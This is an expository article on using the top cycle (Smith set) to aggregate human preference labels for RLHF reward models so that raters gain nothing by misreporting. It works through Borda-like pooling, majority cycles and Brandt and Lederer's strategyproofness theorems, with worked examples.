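# The Top Cycle as a Way to Aggregate Human Preference Labels When Raters May Misreport

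## Preference labels, conflicting raters and misreporting

The top cycle is a voting rule that returns the smallest set of alternatives whose every member beats every alternative outside the set by majority, so it sometimes returns several winners. Voting theorists have known the rule since the early 1970s, often as the Smith set. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers steer their systems by collecting people's judgments of how a system ought to behave. Those people disagree, and some may misreport their judgments to move the result their way. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, proved that under mild conditions and a rather cautious definition of a gain, the top cycle is the only rule based purely on the margins of pairwise votes under which voters gain nothing from false reports.

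### From a label to a trained model

A rater is anyone, paid or not, whose preference judgments a developer collects. Usually, the rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the response she thinks is better. That mark is a preference label. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the services through which developers have found raters. Some developers ask for a ranking of several responses and then split it into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gives six labels.

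The developer next fits a reward model to the labels. This is a function, normally a neural network, that gives every response a score r. What connects scores to labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under it, the probability that a rater prefers response x to response y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers x to y depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if x leads by one point and 88 per cent if x leads by two. The developer fits the model by choosing the scores that make the labels in the dataset most probable, which means minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all labels. If 70 of 100 raters prefer x to y and there are no other labels, the best fit gives x a lead of about 0.85, the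 value at which the formula gives 70 per cent. The only effect of the 30 labels for y is to make that lead smaller.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then scores the language model's responses, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that in the ideal solution the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the training. A lead of 0.85 in score multiplies the odds of x against y by 7/3 when β is 1, and by about 69 when β is 5. Training can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's behaviour, and a rater who shifts the scores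 a little may change that behaviour a lot.

### Why labels differ

Two raters who label the same pair of responses often mark different ones as better. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this disagreement noise when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, which better instructions or a second look would generally fix.

Raters who honestly disagree still disagree after a second look. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose, and neither has made an error. The differences can be wide. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites the PRISM dataset, in which the preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries turned out to be subjective and dependent on context. In such cases there is no true label for the developer to recover, so combining the labels means deciding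 whose preference prevails.

Noise and disagreement are harder to separate than this suggests. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels express no preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political question twice, months apart, often answered almost at random. Other raters make up a preference on the spot, or read "helpful" as "informative" while others read it as "emotionally supportive". Purely random labels would tend to cancel out in a large pool, but these did not. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

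A misreporting rater, by contrast, knows her preference and reports something else. She may do so because she cares about the outcome and expects the trained model to suit her better if she lies. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes participants who misreport in this way to improve their own welfare. Such a rater has no reason to lie if the developer combines the labels so that no false label could bring about a result she prefers. A rule for combining labels is strategyproof if this holds for every rater, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this definition to trained models, requiring that no rater can raise her expected value from the model by labelling according to preferences other than her own.

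Strategyproofness concerns only raters who want a particular outcome, and a rater who works for money may have no stake in the model. If her pay depends on the number of labels, she may click without reading. If the developer compares her labels with those of her colleagues, she may mark whichever response she expects them to mark. Her false labels serve her income, which a change of voting rule does not affect. A careless rater isn't aiming for any result, so her labels are in effect noise, although the experiment by Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that such noise is not always harmless.

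### Pooling labels is a form of voting

Developers commonly pool everyone's labels, ignore who gave them, and fit one reward model to them all. When raters honestly disagree, this procedure is an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the voting rule as the Borda count. In its familiar form, voters rank the alternatives and each alternative earns points by rank, for example two for first place, one for second and none for third. Equivalently, each alternative earns one point for every comparison it wins, so the count applies directly to preference labels.

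Halpern and colleagues explain why pooled fitting leads to Borda. At the best fit, the average win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for each response against the other candidates must equal the rate in the labels. Otherwise, the developer could improve the fit by raising or lowering that response's score. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank the responses by their average win rates in the labels, which is the Borda order.

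The proof assumes that the developer knows the raters' preferences on every pair and can score each response separately. Real datasets cover few of the possible pairs, and a real reward model scores all responses with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks one response above another although every rater prefers the other. The Borda count is therefore an idealised but serviceable description of what pooling does. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it in a simulation where all raters agreed on the value of most alternatives and split evenly on the rest, half finding them excellent and half worthless. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average value that raters placed on the alternatives. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers implicitly use the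 Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral between ways of aggregating. A developer who first reduces the labels on each pair to a single majority label, as many do, instead gets the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win.

The Borda count rewards exaggeration. Suppose three raters label every pair among four responses. One of them, Alice, prefers A to B to C to D, and the other two prefer C to B to D to A. At one point per comparison won, C has 7 points, B has 6, A has 3 and D has 2, so Alice's third choice wins. If she falsifies two of her six labels, marking B over A and D over C, B rises to 7 points and C falls to 6. B then wins, which Alice prefers. She can still label B and C truthfully against each other, because misreporting how they compare with other responses is enough to change the winner. *A voting theory primer for rationalists*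 imagines a dialogue between Borda and his contemporary Nicolas de Condorcet. Condorcet complains that voters will put a hopeless candidate second to keep points from a serious rival, and that somebody could then win because nobody took him seriously. Borda answers only that he made his method for honest men.

By contrast, Wojtowicz and colleagues recently showed that pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule under three conditions: raters' preferences are linear in a fixed set of features of the responses, raters label without noise, and the model in use faces the same mix of choices that the raters labelled. This is consistent with the example of Alice because the model in their analysis chooses between two responses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, rather than always giving the one with the higher score. This affects everyone's welfare in the same way as picking a rater at random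 for each query and following her label, so a false label only raises the chance of the response that the rater likes less. The incentive to exaggerate returns once the developer uses the scores to pick the best response and trains the model strongly towards it.

### Majority margins and majority cycles

Condorcet proposed comparing each pair of alternatives separately. The majority margin of x over y is the number of raters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. An alternative with a positive margin over every other one is a Condorcet winner. In the example above, C is a Condorcet winner because it beats A and B by two raters to one and D by three to none. Alice's false labels reduce C's win over D to two to one and leave its other results unchanged. C is still the Condorcet winner, so a rule that elects the Condorcet winner would have given her no reason to lie.

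A voting rule is pairwise if its result depends only on the majority margins. Borda is pairwise because the sum of an alternative's margins determines its points. The top cycle is also pairwise, but it uses only the direction of each majority, not its size.

There may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose one rater prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This is a majority cycle, and every alternative in it loses to another. Each rater's preferences are consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the developer combines them. Condorcet published this observation in 1785. Cycles can also arise in large groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents the example with a third of a population in place of each rater.

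When majority preferences form a cycle, the winner can depend on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by a margin of 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest of the three majorities, elects B.

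### Why a single winner is too much to ask

A rule that always names exactly one winner, even from a cycle, can still give voters a reason to lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if there are at least three alternatives and any of them can win, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. With two alternatives, majority rule avoids the problem, because a false vote can only help the side that the voter opposes.

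If a rule elects Condorcet winners and breaks the three-rater cycle by choosing a single winner, some rater can gain by misreporting. Suppose the rule chooses A. The rater who prefers B to C to A then gets her worst outcome. If she marks C over B instead, C beats both its rivals by two to one and wins as the Condorcet winner, which she prefers to A. If the rule chose B or C, one of the other raters could gain in the same way.

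Brandt and Lederer, like several earlier critics of the theorem, question the requirement that a rule choose a single winner. If half the voters favour a and half favour b, no rule that treats all voters alike and both alternatives alike can choose a single winner from the votes alone. The cycle is a tie of the same kind, because replacing A with B, B with C and C with A gives the same three rankings. A rule may therefore return all the tied alternatives and leave the choice among them to a later step, the final selection, which uses a method that does not depend on the votes, such as a lottery or a chairperson's decision.

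This changes the situation for the rater who prefers B to C to A. If the rule returns all three alternatives when she is honest, her false label still makes C the sole winner, but now she avoids the risk of A and gives up any chance of B. Her ranking alone does not settle whether that is an improvement, and Brandt and Lederer do not count it as one. That decision matters a great deal, because several earlier theorems extend the negative result to rules that return sets by assuming more about what raters want. For instance, they assume that someone who prefers a to b to c will lie to change the outcome from the set of a and c to b alone.

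## How the top cycle is computed from pairwise votes

A set of alternatives is dominant if each of its members beats every alternative outside the set by majority. A Condorcet winner forms a dominant set by itself. The set of all alternatives is also dominant, because nothing lies outside it, so at least one dominant set always exists.

Dominant sets are nested: of any two, one contains the other. Brandt and Lederer prove this by contradiction. Suppose neither of two dominant sets X and Y contained the other. Then X would have a member x outside Y, and Y would have a member y outside X. Since both sets are dominant, x and y would each beat the other, which is impossible. The dominant sets therefore form a series, each inside the next, and exactly one of them, the top cycle, is the smallest.

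The top cycle can also be defined in terms of paths. If we draw an arrow from x to y whenever x beats or ties y, the top cycle is the set of alternatives from which we can reach every other alternative by following arrows. This is the same set as the smallest dominant set. An alternative outside the smallest dominant set loses to every member, so no arrow leads into the set from outside, and the outsider cannot reach the members. A member x can reach every other alternative. If there were some that x could not reach, each of them would beat x and everything x can reach, since a loss or tie would give x a path to it. These alternatives would then form a dominant set that lacks x. Because dominant sets are nested, that set would be smaller than the smallest dominant set, which is impossible.

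A tie counts as an arrow in both directions. Counting only outright wins gives a different rule, the Schwartz set, which Brandt and Lederer put aside because it violates mild conditions on consistency and strategyproofness.

### From labels to winners

With m alternatives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The developer computes the majority margin for each pair, draws the arrows, and then finds the strongly connected components, which are groups whose members can all reach one another by following arrows. Every pair has an arrow in at least one direction, so these groups can be ranked from top to bottom, and the top group is the top cycle. The standard algorithms of Tarjan and Kosaraju find the groups in time proportional to the number of arrows. *Tournaments in COMSOC* (Suksompong, 2024) accordingly gives the running time as order m².

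Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, describe another method that is easy to carry out by hand. Every member of the top cycle beats every outsider, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders, so the alternatives with the most wins are always members. The method starts with those alternatives and keeps adding any that beat or tie with one already in the set, until no more can be added.

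Once the developer has the margins, computing the top cycle is easy even for 100 responses, which make 4,950 pairs. The main expense is collecting the labels. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) shows that any deterministic procedure for finding the top cycle must, in the worst case, look up a number of contests that grows with m². A small top cycle can take far fewer. If one of the 100 responses beats all the others, a knockout of 99 contests leaves it as the only candidate, and fewer than 99 further contests confirm that it beats the rest. The developer also needs to take less care with the losing responses. Brandt and Lederer point out that the winners stay the same if she drops a losing response or if raters change their minds about which of two losing responses is better.

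### Four responses and five raters

Suppose five raters compare responses A, B, C and D. Raters 1 and 2 rank them ABCD from best to worst, raters 3 and 5 rank them BCDA, and rater 4 ranks them DABC. Each cell of the table gives the row response's majority margin over the column response.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | – | 5 | 3 |
| **C** | −1 | −5 | – | 3 |
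| **D** | 1 | −3 | −3 | – |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. This cycle includes all four responses, so each can reach every other and all four are in the top cycle. The method by hand also selects all four. It starts with A and B, which have two wins each, adds D because D beats A, and then adds C because C beats D.

If rater 5 reports BCAD instead of BCDA, only her label for A against D changes, but A then beats D by three raters to two. Since A already beat B and C, it becomes the Condorcet winner, and changing this one label shrinks the top cycle from all four alternatives to A alone.

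The jump is large because the top cycle ignores the size of a majority. If D beats A by a single vote, the cycle closes just as it would if the win were unanimous. The same jump can happen with more alternatives. When the majorities put the alternatives in a consistent order, the first one wins alone, but reversing only the contest between first and last puts all of them in one cycle. A rater who is pivotal on that pair has a great deal of influence, but strategyproofness is about whether she has a reason to lie, and influence alone does not give her one.

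### A winner that every rater ranks below another

C is among the four winners even though all five raters rank B above it. If the final selection is a lottery with equal chances, C is chosen a quarter of the time. Economists call an alternative like C Pareto-dominated, or more plainly, unanimously dominated.

C is in the top cycle because it beats D, D beats A, and A beats B. Every rater places B above C, so any rater who places C above another alternative also places B above it. B therefore beats everything that C beats, and C can only reach B through at least two other alternatives. Without ties, a unanimously dominated winner requires at least four alternatives, and a Condorcet winner is never unanimously dominated.

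Brandt and Lederer call this the main disadvantage of the top cycle but consider it tolerable. They argue that unanimity becomes unlikely as the number of voters grows, and that most real elections have a Condorcet winner. The first argument is weaker for preference labels. A developer may have only three or five raters for a prompt, and all of them may well agree when one response contains an obvious error, which is also when returning the worse response would be most embarrassing.

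One remedy, which Brandt and Lederer trace to work by Georges Bordes in 1979, is to remove every unanimously dominated alternative and then compute the top cycle of the rest. In the example, the developer removes C, and A, B and D all win because they still form a cycle. Brandt and Lederer report that this procedure is strategyproof, but that computing the top cycle first and then removing the dominated alternatives from it is not.

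In the example both orders give the same result, but they can differ when there is a fifth response. Suppose raters 1 and 2 report ABCDE, raters 3 and 5 report EBCDA, and rater 4 reports DABEC. The contests among the first four responses have the same winners as before. E loses to A, B and D and beats only C, each by three to two. That one win connects E to the cycle, so the top cycle contains all five responses. If the developer now removes C, which B still dominates, the winners are A, B, D and E.

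Rater 4 likes E least of these four winners and can eliminate it by reporting DABCE. C then beats E, so E loses every contest and drops out of the top cycle. The developer removes C as before, leaving A, B and D as the winners. Rater 4 keeps the three winners she prefers and no longer risks getting E. Under the plain top cycle, the same lie would be unattractive because it would leave C among the winners, and she likes C even less than E. Removing C afterwards eliminates that risk.

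If the developer removes C first, C can't connect E to anything. E loses to A, B and D, and those three win, whatever rater 4 reports about C. A rater can still influence which alternatives the developer removes, but only in ways that go against her own preferences. She has to rank an alternative above one she likes better to save it from removal, or below one she likes less to get it removed.

The remedy needs more information than the majority margins contain. Suppose two more raters join the original five, one reporting ABCD and the other DCBA. Their votes cancel out on every pair, so the margins stay the same and B still leads C by 5. But the DCBA rater places C above B, so C is no longer unanimously dominated. A rule that uses only the margins cannot distinguish the two situations, and Brandt and Lederer show that every strategyproof pairwise rule meeting their conditions sometimes returns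 a unanimously dominated alternative. In practice, a developer can easily supply the missing information by counting the raters who labelled each pair, since a margin of 5 is unanimous among five raters but not among seven.

### How many alternatives win in practice

Early theoretical work suggested that the top cycle usually includes every alternative, which would make it of little use. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* recounts two of these results about tournaments, which are sets of majority contests without ties. John Moon and Leo Moser showed in 1962 that if chance decides every contest, the top cycle of a large tournament almost never excludes anything.

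*Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) also reports that Bell found the same in 1981 for a large number of voters who each rank the alternatives at random. This is plausible because, if each contest were a coin toss, the chance that one of ten alternatives wins all nine of its contests would be 10/2⁹, or about 2 per cent.

Real voters do not rank at random, and Condorcet winners are common in real preference data. *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions* (Brandt and Seedig, 2016) sets out to explain why the results above differ so sharply from such data. Seedig's doctoral thesis, *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (2014), gives a longer account. At the time, PrefLib, a public library of preference data, held 354 tournaments, and 345 of them had a Condorcet winner, which means the top cycle contained only one alternative. Seedig also cites empirical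 results in which the top cycle very rarely has more than three members.

His simulations are less encouraging about the remaining cases, where the top cycle doesn't find a single winner and may rule out very few alternatives. He generated rankings for 51 voters and up to 30 alternatives from several statistical models, and compared the top cycle with the crudest rule of this kind, which returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and every alternative otherwise. On average, the top cycle returned almost as many alternatives as the crude rule. With ten or more alternatives, every other rule he tested discarded at least three quarters of them on average, in all the reasonable versions of the models where voters had consistent rankings.

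The best evidence from elections comes from Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*. They used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. Voters rated up to nine parties or candidates, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle, and the cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. Five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

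There were no cycles even when contests were close. In the Dutch sample for 2017, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 voters to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have produced a cycle, but only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked the parties in the one order that favors both reversals, with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third. Barbaro and Kurella attribute the absence of cycles to ideology, because voters tend to rate a party lower the further it is from them on the left-right scale and seldom rank a party in the middle last.

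These figures may make the top cycle look somewhat better than it is. Barbaro and Kurella mention a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections. In most of them, the study found no party that beat all the others, though it always found at least one that no other party beat. An unbeaten party that ties with a rival shares the top cycle with it. It is also unclear whether responses from a language model resemble parties. Raters may judge responses by accuracy, length, tone and caution at once, and these qualities need not line up along one scale.

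### Cycles among language-model responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with at least three raters, the probability of a majority cycle somewhere among m responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂m), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle becomes practically certain as the number of responses grows, which seems to contradict the election data. For three responses, they drew at random the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings, and about 6 per cent of the draws gave a cycle.

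The theorem covers raters who rank at random and raters who follow the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. A Luce rater builds her ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. Responses with larger weights tend to rank higher, but the theorem requires that no weight be more than a fixed multiple of another.

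The top cycle can have just one member even when other responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first beats the second with 51 per cent of raters, the second beats the third with 51 per cent, and the third beats the first with 54 per cent. The fourth response beats each of them with between 51 and 53 per cent, so it is a Condorcet winner and the only member of the top cycle. Barbaro and Kurella found four elections with a cycle below a Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner and no contest is tied, the top cycle has at least three members. It cannot have only two, because one would beat the other as well as every response outside the top cycle, making it a Condorcet winner.

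Liu and colleagues also show that, under the same assumptions, the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as responses are added. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves the probability. With larger panels it falls faster, at a rate that approaches 1/m.

Both results assume that the number of raters stays fixed while the number of responses grows, and this assumption matters. In the Luce model, the probability that a rater places x above y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is another form of the Bradley-Terry formula. If the weights differ and enough raters label every pair, the majority will almost certainly prefer the response with the greater weight in each pair, so the response with the greatest weight will beat all the others. Except where responses are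 equally good, cycles in this model therefore arise by chance when there are few raters, and a developer can reduce them by hiring more raters or comparing fewer responses. Adding raters with the same mix of views would not remove cycles that come from real disagreement, like that of the three raters who rank ABC, BCA and CAB.

A developer who compares four responses to a prompt is far from the limit that the theorems describe, but she may also have only a few raters. None of these studies measured the top cycle on people's labels for real model responses, so its usual size there is an open question. Its size affects how much the rule can contribute to training. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method Smith consistent if the trained model gives only responses from the top cycle. This requirement excludes nothing when every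 response is in the top cycle.

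## What the strategyproofness theorem proves

Preference labels compare single alternatives, so they do not show which of two sets of winners a rater would prefer. Defining strategyproofness for a rule that returns a set therefore requires assumptions about how raters compare sets, which *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) describes as psychological. The top cycle is strategyproof under some of these assumptions but not under others.

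### When one set of winners is better than another

Brandt and Lederer rely on the Fishburn comparison, which goes back to axioms that the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn proposed in 1972. Set X is better than set Y for a rater if she prefers everything that is only in X to all of Y, and all of X to everything that is only in Y. In symbols, the two requirements are

X \ Y ≻ Y and X ≻ Y \ X

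where X \ Y contains the alternatives that are in X but not in Y, and ≻ means that she prefers everything on the left to everything on the right. A requirement holds automatically if the set difference in it is empty.

Under the Fishburn comparison, a rater who prefers a to b to c prefers {a, b} to {a, b, c}, because the sets differ only in c, which she likes least. The comparison does not rank {b} against {a, b, c}, because moving from {a, b, c} to {b} removes the risk of c but also the chance of a. Three alternatives form seven possible sets of winners and therefore 21 pairs of sets, of which the comparison ranks 16. The five pairs it does not rank are {b} against {a, c}, {b} against {a, b, c}, and {a, c} against each of {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}.

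Brandt and Lederer offer two justifications, both of which assume that the rater lacks information about the final selection. In one, a chairperson picks the winner she ranks highest, but the rater does not know her ranking. X is then better than Y exactly when X gives the rater at least as good an outcome under every ranking the chairperson might have, and a better one under at least one. A chairperson who likes c most picks c from {a, b, c} and either a or b from {a, b}. Any other chairperson picks the same alternative from both sets, so {a, b} is better for the rater. Compared with {b}, the set {a, b, c} gives the rater a better outcome if the chairperson likes a most and a worse one if the chairperson likes c most.

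The other justification replaces the chairperson with a lottery. Every alternative has a fixed weight, and a winner's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of all the winners. If a, b and c have weights of 1, 2 and 3, their chances are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 when the winning set is {a, b, c}, while a and b have chances of 1/3 and 2/3 when it is {a, b}. The rater does not know the weights, so X is better than Y only if it has the higher expected value for her under all possible weights and all values that fit her ranking. Dropping c from {a, b, c} always raises the expected value, because she values c less than either a or b. Dropping both a and c may raise or lower it, depending on the weights and on how much she likes b.

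A lie counts as a gain only if this comparison ranks the new result above the honest one. Lederer (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, calls this definition the weak form of strategyproofness. The strong form requires the honest result to be at least as good as every result a rater could get by lying, so a rule fails if any lie leads to a result that the comparison cannot rank against the honest one.

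### A lie that breaks a cycle

An example from Brandt and Lederer shows how much this choice matters. From best to worst, the true rankings are abc for raters 1 and 2, cab for raters 3 and 4, and bca for rater 5. Rater 5 is considering swapping b and c and reporting cba.

Under the Borda count, which pooled reward models approximate, the honest labels give a 6 points, c 5 and b 4. Alternative a wins alone, which is the worst outcome for rater 5. Her lie moves a point from b to c, so c ties with a and the result becomes {a, c}. She gains because she prefers c to a. Under plurality rule, which returns the alternatives with the most first places, the lie changes the result from {a, c} to {c}, and she gains again. Brandt and Lederer list half a dozen other well-known rules under which the same lie works.

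Under the top cycle, all three alternatives win when everyone is honest, because a beats b by four to one, b beats c by three to two, and c beats a by three to two. The lie makes c beat b, so c wins alone. As in the earlier cycle with three raters, the lie removes both the liar's worst alternative and her favourite from the winning set. The Fishburn comparison does not rank {c} against {a, b, c} for her, so the lie does not count as a gain.

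Rater 5 may still prefer {c}. If she thinks c is nearly as good as b and finds a intolerable, she would gladly give up b to avoid a. The top cycle is strategyproof in this example only because the two sets are incomparable, and anyone who thinks she obviously prefers {c} should not regard the rule as strategyproof for her.

### Why no lie leads to a better set

The proof that the top cycle is strategyproof is short. Let Y be the top cycle when a rater labels honestly and X the top cycle after she lies, while everyone else's labels stay the same. Suppose she prefers X to Y. Her honest label on any pair already supports the alternative she prefers, so a lie cannot increase that alternative's margin over the other. This leads to a contradiction both when X is a subset of Y and when X contains an alternative outside Y.

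**X lies inside Y.** Since X is better than Y for the rater, she prefers every member of X to every alternative that dropped out. Her lie could therefore only reduce the margins of X's members over those alternatives. X is dominant after the lie, so its members beat those alternatives then and must also have beaten them before. Before the lie, the members of X also beat everything outside Y, because Y was dominant. X was therefore already a dominant set under the honest labels. Since X is smaller than Y, this contradicts Y being the smallest dominant set.

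Suppose X contains alternatives that are not in Y, and call them Z. The rater prefers every member of Z to every member of Y. Under the honest labels, every member of Y beats every member of Z, because Y is dominant. The lie can only increase these margins, so Y still beats Z afterwards. Every member of Y must then be in X, because a member outside X would lose to all of X, including Z. Since Y is part of X, it also beats everything outside X. Y is therefore a dominant set after the lie and is smaller than X, which contradicts X being the smallest dominant set.

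The argument also holds when the false labels do not form a ranking. A rater who labels pairs one at a time can mark a over b, b over c and c over a, but she still cannot obtain a better set. Skipping a pair does not help her either. A false label moves the margin by two votes against the alternative she prefers, and a skipped pair moves it by one vote in the same direction. Staying away altogether amounts to skipping every pair, so she cannot gain from that. Brandt and Lederer also extend the guarantee to groups of raters who lie together.

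### Which pairwise rules are strategyproof

The proof relies on the top cycle being the smallest dominant set only to rule out a smaller one. Other rules that always return a dominant set, which Brandt and Lederer call dominant set rules, can therefore be strategyproof too, as long as they choose among the dominant sets consistently. A dominant set rule is robust if, whenever its winners under some labels also form a dominant set under other labels, every winner under the other labels belongs to that set.

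The top cycle is a robust dominant set rule. So is the Condorcet rule, the crude rule from Seedig's simulations that returns every alternative unless there is a Condorcet winner. A rule would not be robust if it returned the smallest dominant set for some panels and the second smallest for others, depending on the size of the margins.

The theorems also refer to several conditions that have nothing to do with lying. The table defines each condition and gives a rule that fails it.

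| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | The result depends only on the majority margins. | Return every alternative that at least one rater ranks first. |
| Non-imposition | Each alternative is the only winner under some labels. | With three or more alternatives, return all of them except one that loses to every other. |
| Neutrality | Renaming the alternatives renames the winners and has no other effect. | Return a alone if it at least ties with b and beats everything else. Otherwise use the Condorcet rule. |
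| Homogeneity | Copying the whole panel any number of times leaves the winners the same. | Compute the top cycle, but treat a margin of one vote as a tie. |
| Set non-imposition | Every non-empty set of alternatives is the result under some labels. | With three or more alternatives, use the Condorcet rule, which never returns exactly two of them. |

The first theorem shows that a pairwise rule satisfying non-imposition, neutrality and homogeneity is strategyproof if and only if it is a robust dominant set rule.

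The second theorem singles out one rule. The top cycle is the only pairwise rule that satisfies strategyproofness, set non-imposition and homogeneity.

All five rules in the right-hand column of the table are strategyproof. Those that violate pairwiseness, neutrality or homogeneity are not robust dominant set rules, so the first theorem would be false without these conditions. Brandt and Lederer leave open whether the theorem also needs non-imposition. The rule that treats one-vote margins as ties may interest a developer who doesn't want a single label to decide a contest. She can require a larger lead before counting a win, and the top cycle of the resulting contests is still strategyproof.

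The first theorem covers rules that can use the size of every majority, as Borda and ranked pairs do, but surprisingly, the strategyproof ones use only the direction. A developer who wants this guarantee from a pairwise rule has to treat a win by one vote the same as a win by a hundred, unless she gives up one of the other conditions.

It also follows that the top cycle is the most decisive robust dominant set rule. Every such rule returns a dominant set, and the top cycle is the smallest one, so its winners are always among the winners of any other such rule. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. The top cycle returns A, B and C, but the Condorcet rule returns all four alternatives, because there is no Condorcet winner.

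Set non-imposition, not the first theorem by itself, favours the top cycle over the Condorcet rule. Suppose a robust dominant set rule differs from the top cycle. Then under some labels it returns a dominant set larger than the smallest dominant set, D. If the rule returned exactly D under any other labels, robustness would prevent alternatives outside D from winning under the original labels, but some of them do win there. The rule therefore never returns D and fails set non-imposition. The top cycle can return any set, because there is always a possible panel whose majorities tie the set's members with each other and place them above all other alternatives.

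Brandt and Lederer give a reason to want set non-imposition. Suppose a neutral pairwise rule violates it by never returning some set X. Suppose also that every rater prefers everything in X to everything outside it, that all members of X tie with each other, and that all outsiders do too. The rule must treat all members of X alike and all outsiders alike, so it can return only X, the outsiders or everything. Since it never returns X, all the outsiders win, even though every rater ranks them below everything in X.

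A result is Fishburn-efficient if no other set is better for every rater. Brandt and Lederer also show that the top cycle is always Fishburn-efficient, and that any Fishburn-efficient rule based only on the direction of majorities returns a subset of it. In the earlier example with five raters, the top cycle includes response C even though everyone ranks it below B. The result is still Fishburn-efficient because raters 1 and 2 rank C above D, which is also in the top cycle, so removing C alone does not give them a better set in Fishburn's sense.

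The second theorem resembles the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that dictatorships are the only strategyproof single-winner rules under which every alternative can win. Lederer's theorem requires that every set of alternatives can win, and it shows that the top cycle is then the only strategyproof rule among homogeneous pairwise rules. Lederer sees this as an attractive way out of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem but concedes that one can also read it as an impossibility, because the top cycle can return unanimously dominated alternatives.

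### Proving that there are no others

It is much harder to prove that every strategyproof rule meeting the conditions is a robust dominant set rule. Brandt and Christian Geist suspected part of this in 2016, when a 24-hour computer check showed that the top cycle was the most decisive strategyproof rule of its kind for five, six and seven alternatives without majority ties. Brandt and Lederer replaced the computation with a general proof.

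Brandt and Lederer's main technique is to add two raters with exactly opposite rankings. These raters cancel out on every pair, so a pairwise rule returns the same winners with or without them. Suppose that some change in the labels moves the result from Y to X, and that a rater with a certain ranking would prefer X to Y and could make the same change by misreporting. Brandt and Lederer can then add a rater with that ranking, along with her opposite. She has a reason to lie, so the rule is not strategyproof.

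For example, suppose that swapping two losing alternatives in one rater's ranking changed the set of winners from Y to X. The added rater ranks those two losers first, then the other alternatives outside Y, then those in both sets, and finally those only in Y. She can make the same swap at the top of her ranking, with the same effect. She prefers every new winner to all of Y, and everything in X to the winners that dropped out, so she gains by misreporting. Reordering losers therefore never changes the winners under a strategyproof pairwise rule. Similar arguments show, among other things, that a winner remains a winner when it gains support against another winner.

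Brandt and Lederer prove that an alternative wins alone if and only if it is the Condorcet winner. Non-imposition guarantees that x wins alone under some labels. They can turn these into any labels that make x the Condorcet winner, using only changes that leave the result intact. For the converse, suppose x wins alone although y beats it. Reordering the losers can make y the Condorcet winner without changing the result, but by the first direction y would then have to win. If x and y tie instead, reordering the losers can give both the same margins against every other alternative. Swapping x and y then leaves all margins unchanged, so a neutral rule must return both or neither.

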